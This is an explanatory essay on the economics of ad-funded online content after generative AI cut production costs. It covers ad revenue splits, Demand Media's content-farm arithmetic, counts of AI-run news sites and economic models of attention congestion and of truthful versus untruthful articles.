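# How near-zero production costs change the economics of ad-funded information

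## How advertising pays for information

Advertising pays for much of the information that people read and watch free online. Companies pay publishers to show advertisements beside articles. News sites, recipe blogs and YouTube channels all rely on some version of this arrangement, as commercial radio and television did before them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, generative tools (programs that produce text, images, speech or video from written instructions) have made articles and videos very cheap to produce, but the way advertisers pay for them has changed much less.

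### Information goods and the first copy

An information good, such as an article, a song or a video, costs something to make once and almost nothing to copy. The cost of making the first version is its first-copy cost. A newspaper investigation may take two reporters three months, while sending it to the millionth reader takes very little electricity and bandwidth. Textbooks often assume a fixed cost followed by free copies. Few factories fit this assumption because they eventually run out of capacity, but Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, calls it "the baseline case" for information goods.

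If another copy costs nothing to make, any price above zero turns away somebody who would have benefited from reading. But *Bundling Information Goods*, an economics paper, points out that a price of zero brings in no money to cover the cost of development. Some sellers give away one version and charge for a better one. Varian's example, from around 2001, is Yahoo, which gave away stock prices twenty minutes late and charged $9.95 a month for live ones. With advertising, the reader pays nothing, and a company that wants the reader's attention covers the cost of producing the first copy.

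Advertising income rises with every visit, but an article with a million readers costs about as much to make as one with ten. The cost of making the first copy therefore largely determines which articles are worth publishing, and generative tools reduce that cost.

### Following a dollar to the page

Online advertisers buy impressions, each of which is one showing of one advertisement to one visitor. The CPM (cost per mille, from the Latin for thousand) is the price of a thousand impressions. At a CPM of $3, each impression costs 0.3 cents.

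Small publishers mostly sell ads through an intermediary, such as AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on other people's websites. *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*, by a Google vice president (Taylor, 2023), describes how Google divides the money. When an advertiser spends a dollar through Google Ads, Google Ads keeps about 15 cents and the publisher receives 80% of the rest, or about 68 cents. The 15% is an average, because many advertisers pay per click or per purchase and Google takes no fixed fee on each showing. Google's help page, *AdSense revenue share*, gives the same percentages.

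Big advertisers usually buy through more intermediaries. They use programmatic advertising, in which ad space is auctioned automatically, one impression at a time. A demand-side platform bids for the advertiser and a supply-side platform sells for the publisher. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, traces the money through the transaction logs of advertisers who agree to share them, 66 of them in early 2026. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) splits these advertisers into a better-performing and a worse-performing half. In the better half, about 14 cents of each dollar went on the demand-side platform, data and other buying costs, 13 cents went to the supply-side platform, and 73 cents reached the seller of the space. In the worse half, 70.5 cents reached the seller. These figures exclude agency and ad-serving fees, so the seller's share of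 the whole marketing budget is smaller. Still, publishers receive roughly the same share through AdSense as through the auctions, around 70 cents of the dollar.

Publishers care more about RPM (revenue per mille) than CPM. RPM is the money they receive per thousand page or video views after the intermediaries' cut. Suppose a page carries three ads and each sells at a CPM of $3, a little under the $3.58 that ANA recorded for open auctions in early 2026. A thousand page views then produce 3,000 impressions, for which advertisers pay $9. The publisher keeps 68%, so the RPM is $6.12, or about six-tenths of a cent per page view. Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)* gives a similar example, in which a publisher who earns $0.15 from 25 page views has a page RPM of $6.

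Here RPM is higher than CPM, because one visit shows several ads. On video the gap usually runs the other way, since many views carry no ad at all. Google's *Understand ad revenue analytics*, a help page for YouTube creators, works through a video with 5,000 views, of which 1,000 include one ad and 500 include two. That makes 2,000 impressions. If the advertisers pay $7 in total, the CPM is $3.50. But $7 spread over all 5,000 views is only $1.40 per thousand, and YouTube still has to take its share. (The RPM that YouTube reports to creators also includes paid memberships and similar income, so it can exceed what the ads alone bring in.)

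Prices also depend heavily on who is watching. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), the proceedings of a Columbia University workshop, cites reported YouTube rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States. A video costs the same to make wherever its viewers live, so a producer in a low-wage country has good reason to aim at Americans.

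### Payment before judgement

An online display ad counts as shown very early in a visit. The industry's usual test of whether a reader had a chance to see an ad comes from the Media Rating Council, an American body that sets standards for audience measurement. MRC (2014) requires half of the ad's pixels to be on screen for one continuous second, or for two continuous seconds of play if it is a video ad. A reader can take in a headline and a picture in one second. A reader who leaves a page after five seconds because it is gibberish has already given the publisher an impression it can count.

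An impression ordinarily counts as "served" even if the ad loaded far down the page, where the reader never scrolled. In the ANA's figures for the second quarter of 2026, summarised in Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), intermediaries' costs took 27.2% of spending. Only 45.1% of spending reached impressions that were measurable, viewable, free of fraud and off made-for-advertising sites (sites that buy or attract cheap traffic and show it as many ads as possible). About 28 cents of each dollar went on impressions that failed one of those tests, including 10 cents on ads that were not viewable. The benchmark deducts this loss after the seller's revenue, so the sellers had already received the money and the advertiser bears the loss.

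Most articles and videos are what economists call experience goods, which buyers can judge only after consuming them. Some are hard to judge even then, since a reader who follows a page of medical advice may never find out whether it was right.

Someone who buys a magazine at a newsstand, like someone who opens a free page, has to choose before reading. But the buyer is spending money and so has a reason to consider the magazine's reputation first, while the reader of a free page gives up a few seconds and has much less reason to be careful. Subscriptions put more pressure on the publisher, because subscribers pay for the first month in advance but decide whether to pay for another after reading it. A publisher that depends on subscriptions therefore has to satisfy its readers, whereas one that depends on ad impressions has to get them to open the page.

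Quality still affects advertising income, though more weakly. Ads lower on the page become viewable only if the reader scrolls to them, a longer video can carry ads in the middle, and people return to sites they liked. YouTube also withholds ads from videos it considers unsuitable for advertisers. These effects matter a great deal to a publisher with a reputation to protect, but little to one that expects each visitor to come only once.

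Google tied publishers' earnings more closely to visits when it changed how AdSense pays. AdSense used to pay mainly per click on an ad, but Taylor announced that it would pay per impression from early 2024, so a visitor only has to arrive on the page for the publisher to earn money. Clicks didn't measure an article's quality either, and Google's tests suggested that publishers would earn about the same under both methods.

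### What generative tools make cheaper

Generative tools now do most of the work of assembling an item. Weedon and colleagues describe online tutorials that teach people to run a "faceless" YouTube channel by chaining several tools, using the chatbot Claude for background research, ElevenLabs for the voiceover and Kling for the video. These tools replace a writer, a narrator and a camera crew. Translation and copy-editing have also become cheaper, which helps good writers working in a second language as much as it helps spammers.

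In June 2026, Weedon and colleagues described the cost of producing content as "near-zero". AI companies charge for text by the token, a fragment of a word. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an article of 1,000 words, or roughly 1,400 tokens, costs about 1.4 cents to generate. If the price were ten times higher and the publisher discarded five drafts for every one it published, the article would still cost less than a dollar.

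Video takes far more computing, and its near-zero cost to the people making it depends on a subsidy. Weedon and colleagues report that Sora, OpenAI's app for generating short videos, cost roughly $1 million a day while its users fell from a peak of around a million to fewer than 500,000. That is about a dollar per user per day at the peak and more than two dollars later. These crude averages don't show how many clips each user made or what else the million covered, but they suggest that a short clip cost anywhere from some cents to a few dollars to generate, and that OpenAI was absorbing much of the bill. The company announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, so people who make cheap video may not always have someone else paying for the computing.

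Other costs have hardly moved. Somebody still has to sit through the council meeting or persuade the witness to talk, and rewriting existing text can't replace that. Checking is also still slow. Weedon and colleagues describe work by Chantal Shaib and colleagues at Northeastern University, who had professional editors annotate news articles and answers to questions for signs of AI slop (low-effort content mass-produced with generative tools). The editors' judgments were partly subjective but repeatedly concerned usefulness, accuracy and writing quality. Automated tools could not reliably reproduce them. When producers skip the checking, readers have to do it themselves. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* makes this point about the current wave of slop, which costs almost nothing to make but leaves everyone else with the burden of doubting what they see.

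Another cost is distribution, or getting an item seen. Weedon and colleagues describe a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who learned video generation from YouTube tutorials and made everything on a smartphone with Sora 2. The teenager's motivational videos failed, and videos of a man turning into a snake, a rain of whales and lions loose in Paris followed. The best payout was about €10. In December 2025, a fabricated news report of a coup in France drew over 12 million views on Facebook and earned €7.

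That is less than a tenth of a cent per thousand views, thousands of times lower than the American rates above. The most likely explanation is that the teenager lived in one of the dozens of countries that platforms have long excluded from their payment programmes. Cheap production had solved only part of the teenager's problem, because finding an audience took months of guessing and that audience then brought in almost no advertising money. The teenager used the fame more profitably by selling lessons in AI video at about €10 an hour.

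### Three routes to an audience

An item can reach readers through search, through feeds or through bought traffic, and each route has its own gatekeeper and its own price.

Search engines send publishers visitors who have typed a question. Ordinary listings are free, but there are only a few places near the top of the results, and publishers compete for them through search engine optimization (SEO), which means making pages rank well. Visits that a search engine, platform or AI service sends to another site are called referral traffic. Referral traffic from search falls if the search engine answers the question itself with AI.

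A recommender feed is a stream of items that a platform's algorithm chooses, largely from accounts the user does not follow. Each item has to catch the attention of someone who was not looking for anything in particular. Producers can reach people this way by posting in volume. Weedon and colleagues describe spammers who post large amounts of borderline material, see which of it the algorithm rewards, and then focus on that niche. Google Discover shows phone users a personalised stream of articles, as a feed does, but SEO specialists optimise for it much as they do for search results. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 8,300 AI-generated French news sites run by such specialists.

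Buying traffic is the simplest way to get visitors. The publisher pays for ads elsewhere that send visitors to the page, and profits if a visit earns more than it costs. At the RPM of $6.12 from the earlier example, a publisher who buys visits at 0.4 cents each makes about 0.2 cents per visit. Bought traffic has an explicit price, whereas getting visitors through search and feeds takes labour, failed attempts and luck.

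Some spam networks combine these routes. Many of the "Shrimp Jesus" pictures, surreal AI-generated images that spread widely on Facebook in 2024, came from networks that built a following in the feed and later redirected people to ad-heavy or fraudulent sites.

### Three measures of quality

Whether cheap production has made information worse depends on which information one counts. Published quality is the average quality of everything released. Viewed quality is the same average weighted by views, so an article with a thousand readers counts a thousand times as much as one with a single reader. Best quality is the quality of the best items available.

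Suppose an editor scores five articles on a subject 4, 5, 6, 6 and 9 out of 10. Published quality, the average score, is 6. Viewed quality, the average weighted by views, is also 6 if each article gets the same number of views. If 45 machine-made pages are then added, each scoring 2, published quality falls to 2.4. Viewed quality falls to 5.6 if search engines and feeds send a tenth of views to the new pages, and to 4 if they send half. Best quality stays at 9 in both cases, provided that the author of the best article keeps writing. If that author loses too much income and stops, the best available article scores 6, however well the pages are ranked.

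The measures can also move in opposite directions. Scientific American's essay argues that earlier floods of cheap material lowered average quality but still produced some work of lasting value. It points to Grub Street, the London district of hack writers in the early 1700s, whose market Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for, and to the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas running in America by 1908. Because the essay draws its examples from work that survived, they are better evidence that a flood can contain good work than of how often it does. Printing and cinema also cut the cost of copies and showings rather than of the original work, since somebody still had to write every pamphlet and shoot every film.

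## When a page pays for itself: content farms before and after AI

The labour of writing limited how many pamphlets were worth printing in Grub Street. A web publisher faces the same limit but can calculate it more easily, by estimating what a page costs and what each view will earn.

### The publishing decision

A publisher who cares only about money should publish a page if

V × RPM / 1,000 > c + k

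where V is the number of views the publisher expects over the page's lifetime, c is the first-copy cost and k is the distribution cost. Suppose the RPM is $5 and distribution is free. An article that costs $15 to write then needs 3,000 views to break even. One that costs five cents to generate needs 10.

Publishers rarely know in advance which pages will find readers, so they have to judge profitability by the batch. A thousand articles cost $15,000 at $15 each and $50 at five cents each. At an RPM (revenue per thousand views) of $5, a page with 10,000 views earns $50. The five-cent batch therefore breaks even if one page reaches 10,000 views and nobody reads the rest, while the $15 batch needs 300 such pages. A publisher paying $15 an article has to choose subjects carefully, but one paying five cents can publish everything and see which pages find readers.

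Publishers who buy their traffic pay for each visit. At an RPM of $5, each view earns half a cent. If a visit costs 0.4 cents, a tenth of a cent is left to pay for the article, so the $15 article needs 15,000 visits to break even and the five-cent article needs 50. If visits cost more than half a cent, every article loses money, however cheap it is to produce.

### How many pages a topic can support

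Other publishers can do the same arithmetic. Suppose the ads on all the pages about one topic, such as getting wasps out of a swimming pool, bring in R dollars in total, and N pages share the money. The average page earns R/N. As long as that is more than c + k, somebody can profit by adding another page, and each new page leaves less for the others. Economists call this free entry: new producers keep arriving until the next item earns no more than it costs. Entry stops when R/N = c + k, which gives

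N = R / (c + k)

The table takes a topic with R = $3,000, or 600,000 views at an RPM of $5.

| First-copy cost (c) | Distribution cost (k) | Number of pages (N) | Average views per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0 | 200 | 3,000 |
| $0.05 | $0 | 60,000 | 10 |
| $15 | $1 | about 188 | 3,200 |
| $0.05 | $1 | about 2,860 | 210 |
| $0 | $1 | 3,000 | 200 |

If distribution is free, cutting the first-copy cost from $15 to five cents multiplies the number of pages by 300. If distribution costs a dollar a page, the same cut multiplies it by about 15, and cutting the first-copy cost to zero would add only about 140 more pages. Once the first-copy cost is near zero, the distribution cost determines the number of pages.

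Cheap production also changes who gets the money. Under free entry, publishers as a group spend all of R on costs. If an article costs $15 to write and $1 to distribute, about $2,810 of the $3,000 goes to writing. If writing costs five cents instead, about $2,860 goes to distribution, so most of the topic's ad revenue goes to those who sell visibility, such as search consultants, owners of well-ranked sites and platforms that sell traffic.

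The formula is rough. It holds R fixed, although a flood of bad pages could drive searchers away from a topic. It also uses averages, although a few pages near the top of the results get most of the views. This uneven split doesn't affect the formula if publishers can't tell beforehand which pages will win. But a publisher who can tell, perhaps because it owns a site that Google already ranks well, keeps making a profit after everyone else has stopped. And k is unlikely to stay at a dollar, since publishers competing for the same few places will spend more to get them.

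### Demand Media's arithmetic

A content farm mass-produces cheap items, choosing them for the traffic and ad revenue it expects them to bring. The best-documented example, Demand Media, predates generative AI. It owned the how-to site eHow and went public in January 2011, which required it to publish its figures.

Most publishers make an article and then look for advertisers. Demand Media instead estimated what an item would earn before anyone made it, then pushed the cost of production below that, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2009). The company's annual report for 2011 (*Form 10-K*) describes a rule close to the formula above. Its staff used search data to find titles with "a predicted economic return above a minimum threshold".

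In WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, a radio interview, Daniel Roth, who wrote about Demand Media for Wired, explained how the company produced one article. An algorithm compared popular search terms with the keywords advertisers were paying for and the pages already online. One result was "cake" and "butterfly", which had high ad rates and few competing pages. A second algorithm found longer searches that contained both words. Proofreaders, paid eight cents a time, then turned the search terms into the title "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer claimed the title and wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor checked it for $2.50.

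That comes to about $17.70. Roizen (2010), in *Demand Media files for IPO*, reported that the company's RPM was $11.81 in the first half of 2010, up from $10.03 a year earlier. This figure covered the company's own sites, which earned $46.06 million on 3.9 billion page views, according to the Demand Media IPO blog, whose author had freelanced for the company. At that rate the butterfly article needed about 1,500 views. Those views could build up over years, because Demand Media avoided subjects that would go out of date. Gil, an employee of the rival Answers.com, wrote in Managing Greatness' *Large-Scale Content-Creation Sites* (2010) that the company required subjects that people were searching for and advertisers were bidding on, and articles that would stay useful for a long time. Searches and a long life raise V, and advertisers' bids raise the RPM.

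These criteria excluded most news. Roth said advertisers wouldn't pay to appear beside breaking or political stories, because they wanted readers who were about to buy something.

Demand Media replaced its editors' judgement with the algorithm because the algorithm's titles earned more, 4.9 times as much per item according to Poynter. The freelancer thought any decent blog could match the company's revenue per view, which was about two-thirds of a cent across all its page views, including those on customers' sites where it shared the revenue. These figures are compatible because revenue per item depends on views as well as RPM. An algorithm could raise revenue per item by finding subjects that more people searched for, without raising the price of an ad.

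Demand Media spent very little on distributing each article, because search engines sent it readers for free. About 40% of page views on its own sites came directly from search engines, according to the prospectus for its share sale, which Danny Sullivan quoted in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO*. For eHow, Google search alone supplied 60%, according to Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010). The prospectus also warned investors that the company might have to buy traffic if its rankings fell, in which case k in the formula would no longer be close to zero.

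Free distribution encouraged content farms to publish near-duplicate articles. Sullivan found an eHow page that listed two articles called "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and another called "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards". One article would have served readers, and Sullivan could see no reason for the others except to catch people who typed the words in a different order. If each wording attracts its own searches, each can pay for its own $15 article.

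### What an article returned

The prospectus contained one direct measure of whether the articles paid. Those that eHow published in the third quarter of 2008 had produced an internal rate of return of 58% by the end of June 2010, meaning that a bank would have had to pay 58% interest on the same money to produce the same stream of payments.

Managing Greatness took the 58% to mean total profit, so a $15 article would have brought in $23.70. But an internal rate of return is normally an annual rate. At 58% a year, a $15 article that earned equal amounts over the following seven quarters would have brought in about $23, or more if its income grew over time, as the company reported for these articles. So a $15 article had probably brought in at least $23 within two years and was still earning.

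This is good evidence that the model could work, but it covers only one quarter's output. Demand Media warned investors not to treat the figure as a guide to other quarters, and said it chose this one because it was the oldest to use the core of the process it was then using. Managing Greatness suspected that the company might have picked its best quarter.

The company as a whole had never made a profit. It lost $22 million in 2009 on revenue of $198 million, of which its own websites brought in only $73 million. Much of the rest came from registering internet domain names. According to Managing Greatness, the losses probably included write-downs of unsuccessful earlier purchases, so they don't prove that the articles lost money. But the company's accounting also made its losses look smaller. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) reported that the company spread the cost of each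 article over five years, which apparently no other online publisher did. Four-fifths of the cost therefore fell in later years. Poynter had expected the company to pay its freelancers $17 million in 2009, so this method could have reduced that year's loss by as much as $13.6 million, before counting costs carried over from earlier years.

The method made sense if articles earned money for five years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, delayed the share sale while it examined the question. Jarvey (2011) reported in *Will an IPO Still Be In Demand?* that analysts told the Los Angeles Business Journal approval could greatly change the prospects of similar companies.

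### The flotation

Investors had fewer doubts about Demand Media. Its shares were priced at $17 and closed at $22.65 on their first day of trading, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011). That valued the company at nearly $1.9 billion, compared with $1.56 billion for the New York Times Company. By then, Demand Media had 13,000 freelance writers, editors and producers, who produced more than 5,000 articles and videos a day, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek extract in RealClearMarkets' *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (2011).

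Even so, this was far below what the company had hoped. Roth said in the radio interview that its chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, expected to reach a million items a month within a year. Extracts from the prospectus in TheDomains' *Demand Media Files For Its IPO Today* (2010) show a daily average of about 5,700 in the second quarter of 2010, or roughly 173,000 a month. At $17.70 each, a million items would have cost $17.7 million a month, about what Poynter had expected the company to pay its freelancers in all of 2009. At five cents each, they would cost $50,000.

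Rosenblatt denied that Demand Media was a content farm and told reporters that each article was "actually touched by 14 humans". A week before the company went public, Google had announced that it might act against content farms. Its Panda update to search rankings the following month began Demand Media's decline.

### Associated Content and Suite101

Demand Media had several rivals, which differed mainly in who bore the risk that nobody would read an article. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) noted that all of them assumed online content had to be made on a massive scale to be profitable.

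Demand Media mostly paid writers a fixed fee and took the risk that an article would earn less than that. Associated Content, which Yahoo bought for $90 million in 2010, took submissions from the public and paid small fees plus bonuses based on page views. Suite101, a Canadian company, gave writers a share of the ad revenue from their own articles and generally no fee.

Under a revenue share, the publisher's first-copy cost is close to zero because it owes the writer nothing until the page earns something. The publisher can therefore accept almost any article, and the writer has to judge whether it will earn enough to justify the work. If a writer receives half the revenue at an RPM of $5, an article with 3,000 views pays $7.50, half of what Demand Media would have paid upfront. Writers could stop if their articles earned less than their time was worth, which limited Suite101's volume even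 though it paid almost nothing for each additional article. A publisher that uses generative tools also pays very little per article, but it doesn't have this limit because it doesn't depend on writers.

### Counting the AI-run farms

The most widely quoted count of AI-run content farms comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by NewsGuard analysts Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, includes a site only if it meets four criteria. There must be clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content, and strong evidence that nobody supervises it properly, such as chatbot error messages left in the articles. The site must also look as if journalists write it, and it must not clearly disclose that its content is AI-generated.

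NewsGuard had found 150 such sites when it launched its tracker in 2023, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* later put the total at 966. On 17 March 2026 the total was 3,006, again in 16 languages. It had doubled in a year, and The Decoder reported that it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Cuarto Poder's *Hay 3 mil 800 sitios de noticias creados con IA* gives a more recent count of over 3,800, with more than half of the sites in English.

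The growth is real, but the early and late figures aren't strictly comparable. NewsGuard first counted sites that AI produced "mostly or entirely" and now counts those where AI produced a substantial portion of the content. It also changed its search method, and in March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a detection service built with Pangram Labs, whose software recognises AI-written text. The software flags sites, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove the false positives. NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers and platforms, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

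NewsGuard's March total is probably too low. In July 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) put the number of French AI-generated news sites alone at more than 15,000. That is about five times NewsGuard's total for all languages and nearly double Jean-Marc Manach's earlier count of 8,300. New sites can't explain such a wide gap. Some of it must come from NewsGuard's requirement for strong evidence that a site is unsupervised, and some from differences in how hard each team looked for French sites.

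None of these counts measures readership. A site that costs almost nothing to fill can stay online for years with hardly any visitors, so the number of sites can rise much faster than the number of readers.

### What the money buys now

Sadeghi and colleagues found that AI content farms typically publish dozens of articles a day, and that many depend on programmatic advertising for revenue. At five cents an article, 50 articles a day cost $2.50, or about $900 a year. If ads earn $5 per thousand views, the whole site needs 500 views a day to cover that cost. At Demand Media's $17.70 an article, it would need about 177,000 views a day.

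Such a site needs very few staff. According to Cuarto Poder, WeNews, which launched recently in Italy's Trentino-Alto Adige region, uses AI to gather news from other websites and describes itself as a real-time outlet covering Italy and the world without editors. Italy's press federation and the government's undersecretary for publishing have taken action against it. The search specialists behind the French sites are themselves skilled in distribution.

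Some operators get distribution by buying established news sites, which usually already have a place in Google's rankings, links from other sites and readers who know their names. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026) lists the titles that the news site Futurism had linked to the company, whose owners claimed 50 million page views a month. At an RPM of $5, that would bring in $250,000 a month, enough to pay for five million five-cent articles, so the cost of generating text can't have been a serious constraint.

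The purchase price of a site is a distribution cost that the buyer spreads over every article published there. Suppose an operator pays $50,000 for a local news site and publishes 50 articles a day on it for two years. The site then costs $1.37 for each of the 36,500 articles, about 27 times the five cents it cost to generate the text. Buying a lapsed web address is a cheaper way to do the same thing. In early 2024 The Hairpin, a discontinued blog with a loyal following, came back as an AI clickbait site under a new owner.

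An operator that buys a site for its name can also lose the value of that name. Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (30 September 2026) that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing across its network, at least temporarily, after Futurism's investigation. The company could regenerate its articles for a few cents each, but the sites are worth what it paid only if readers, search engines and advertisers continue to treat them as news.

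## What economic models predict when cheap content competes for attention

The free-entry formula predicts how many pages a topic will attract but treats them as interchangeable. Two economic models, one from the era of junk mail and the other from 2025, allow for differences in quality, so they can also show which items survive when production gets cheaper.

### The least profitable sender

*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003) studied bulk mail, spam email and telemarketing. People receive these messages without asking for them and must make some effort, such as opening an envelope, to find out whether one is worth having. Americans left 46% of their bulk mail unopened.

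Suppose senders send n messages and the reader opens m of them, choosing at random. The reader then opens any given message with probability m/n. A sender earns nothing from an unopened message, so sending pays if

(m / n) × profit from an opened message > cost of sending

The senders with the most to gain send first, and others follow until the last one's gain only equals the cost of sending. This least profitable sender determines how crowded the mailbox gets. When sending becomes cheaper, even less profitable senders join in.

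Messages look alike until they are opened, so the reader keeps opening them until the effort of opening another exceeds what an average message is worth. An extra junk message may therefore take the place of a better one among those the reader opens. It also lowers the average, so the reader opens fewer. The sender bears none of this harm. Anderson and de Palma liken the reader's attention to a common fishing ground that everyone overfishes.

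An example with invented numbers shows how much the cost of sending matters. A reader opens 50 messages from a pool of 100 useful messages and 10,000 junk messages. If opened, a useful message is worth $1 to its sender and a junk message is worth two cents.

| Cost of sending one message | Junk messages sent | Useful messages among the 50 opened |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00005 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| $0.0002 | 4,900 | 1 |
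| $0.001 | 900 | 5 |
| $0.02 | 0 | 50 |

At the lowest sending cost, the reader opens one message in 202, so a junk message earns about a hundredth of a cent on average. That is twice what it costs to send, so all the junk senders send their messages. At two cents a message, a junk message would lose money unless the reader was certain to open it, so only the useful senders remain.

Senders of useful messages gain when sending costs more. Each earns an average of just under half a cent when sending is almost free, but 48 cents when it costs two cents. The reader may gain even more. Suppose a useful message is worth 20 cents to the reader, junk is worth nothing, and each message takes 0.004 cents more effort to open than the one before. When all the junk arrives, the average message is worth 0.2 cents, and the reader stops after opening about 50. If sending costs slightly more than two cents,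 only the 100 useful messages arrive, and the reader opens them all.

Anderson and de Palma prove a general version of this result. When readers leave some messages unopened, a small tax on sending makes senders and readers better off as a group, counting the tax revenue, as long as the messages that earn senders the most are at least as valuable to readers as the rest. When readers open everything and want more, a subsidy makes the group better off instead. Generative tools act like a subsidy on each additional item, and web readers were leaving most pages unopened long before these tools arrived.

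*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about goods that people pay for. In its model, every AI-made item adds to the noise that all consumers must search through. If consumers are sensitive enough to the noise, cheaper AI production lowers total welfare even though prices fall. Readers of free pages would not benefit from lower prices.

*Markets for Attention* (Sunder, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) reports two laboratory experiments in which senders paid postage on email. Senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, as Anderson and de Palma's model predicts. But recipients did not treat the postage on a message as a sign of its importance. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the model requires recipients only to notice that their mail has improved, not to judge each message by its postage. Noticing the improvement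 may take longer than an experiment.

### When junk pays better than useful work

In the example, the useful messages also earned their senders the most. Anderson and de Palma consider this natural for advertising, since a firm makes a sale only if the reader wants what it is selling. They also analyze the opposite case, in which more useful messages earn their senders less, and call the result "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the saying that bad money drives out good.

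Suppose junk messages are worth $1 each to their senders and useful ones are worth two cents. Raising the cost of sending would then remove the useful messages first. Readers who expect only junk may stop opening messages, leaving nobody with a reason to send them. Anderson and de Palma note that some people had already closed email accounts because of spam.

Ad-funded publishing falls between the two cases. Because advertisers pay per impression, a useful page earns more than a useless one only if it attracts more views or a better class of advertiser. Demand Media's algorithm selected for those qualities, which favoured cake decorating over news. A fee for publishing would therefore remove the pages with the lowest expected ad revenue, which might include reports on council meetings.

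The fee would still hurt bulk publishers most. A charge of $1 per article raises the cost of a five-cent article to $1.05, 21 times as much, but raises the cost of a $500 article by only 0.2%. A publisher who posts a thousand pages in the hope that one succeeds would pay another $1,000. So Anderson and de Palma's remedy would probably reduce the number of pages published, but it wouldn't reliably raise the average quality of ad-funded pages.

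### Filters in place of postage

Bill Gates once suggested charging a penny or less per email, an amount ordinary users would hardly notice but spammers could not afford. Email providers relied on filters instead. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) put the volume of spam at about 100 billion messages a day, most of which providers removed before they reached the junk folder.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, or roughly $5.50 per million messages at 100 billion messages a day. Spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or $100 for every dollar that spammers and merchants received. Rao and Reiley say this cost would have been much higher without private spending on anti-spam technology.

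Filters can also become inadequate if sending gets cheaper. In the earlier example, suppose a filter removes 99 of every 100 junk messages and no useful ones. When a message costs $0.00005 to send, 100 junk messages get through alongside the 100 useful ones, so half of what the reader opens is useful. If the cost falls to a tenth of that, junk senders can profitably send 190,000 messages, of which 1,900 get through. On average, only 2.5 of every 50 messages the reader opens are then useful.

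Anderson and de Palma's results still hold when readers sort their own mail at a glance. But those readers discard mail on subjects that don't interest them, which is different from a search engine putting better pages first.

When ranking depends partly on popularity, average returns still fall as entry gets cheaper, but attention concentrates on a few winners. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) derives this result from a model of software makers who compete for a fixed amount of attention. Entry follows the free-entry formula, and products that already have users attract more of them. Apple's App Store fits this pattern. Close to a quarter of its roughly 1.9 million apps have fewer than 100 downloads, and the top 1% of earning publishers take about 94% of American revenue. If online articles behave the same way, a flood of cheap pages would mostly take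 attention from other obscure pages and hurt new writers more than established ones. This is only a hypothesis about articles, because the paper combines existing theories and does not estimate its model from data.

A company that owned the mailbox could also charge senders for access. Anderson and de Palma show that a profit-seeking owner would raise the price until readers opened everything. If readers opened only half the messages, each sender would pay twice as much for a message sure to be opened, so the owner could deliver half as many for the same revenue and save on delivery. YouTube and Facebook own similar channels but let people post for free. They earn money from ads shown beside the posts, so crowding costs them little revenue until it drives viewers away.

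### Truthful and untruthful articles

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, built their model around publishers who live on visits. A visit earns the same whether the article is true or false, and readers pay nothing. The mix of true and false articles depends on

- w, the share of informed readers, who recognise untruthful articles without effort and skip them, while all other readers divide their time over everything;
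- θ (theta), the cost of an untruthful article relative to a truthful one, so that at θ = 0.2 a false article costs a fifth as much to produce;
- σ (sigma), the attention exponent, which lies between 0 and 1 and determines how fast reading time grows with supply. At σ = 0.5, four times as many articles produce twice as much reading.

If both groups place the same value on new information, the untruthful share of what publishers produce is

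P = 1 − [w/(1 − w) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

or zero where the bracket exceeds 1.

The threshold comes from what the first false article would earn in a market that contains only truthful ones. If 70% of readers are informed, a false article gets visits only from the other 30%, so it earns 30% of what a truthful one earns. It is worth producing only if it also costs less than 30% as much. In general, false articles appear once θ falls below 1 − w. Above that level, the first one would lose money, so publishers still produce none if the cost falls slightly but θ stays above the threshold.

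Below the threshold, the number of false articles keeps growing, which spreads uninformed readers' time more thinly across true and false articles. As truthful articles become scarce, each one gets more of the informed readers' time. The growth stops when a dollar spent on a truthful article earns as much as a dollar spent on a false one.

The table shows the result for w = 0.7 and σ = 0.5. The last two columns also depend on how steeply publishers' costs rise with output, and use the value from Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's charts.

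| θ | Untruthful share of articles (P) | Untruthful share of reading time | Truthful articles (index) | All articles (index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 28% | 74 | 218 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 58% | 50 | 749 |

The quality of published articles falls much faster than the quality of what people read, because informed readers spend no time on false articles. Truthful output also falls, by half at θ = 0.1, because uninformed readers spend less time on each truthful article and false articles use up some of the publishers' capacity.

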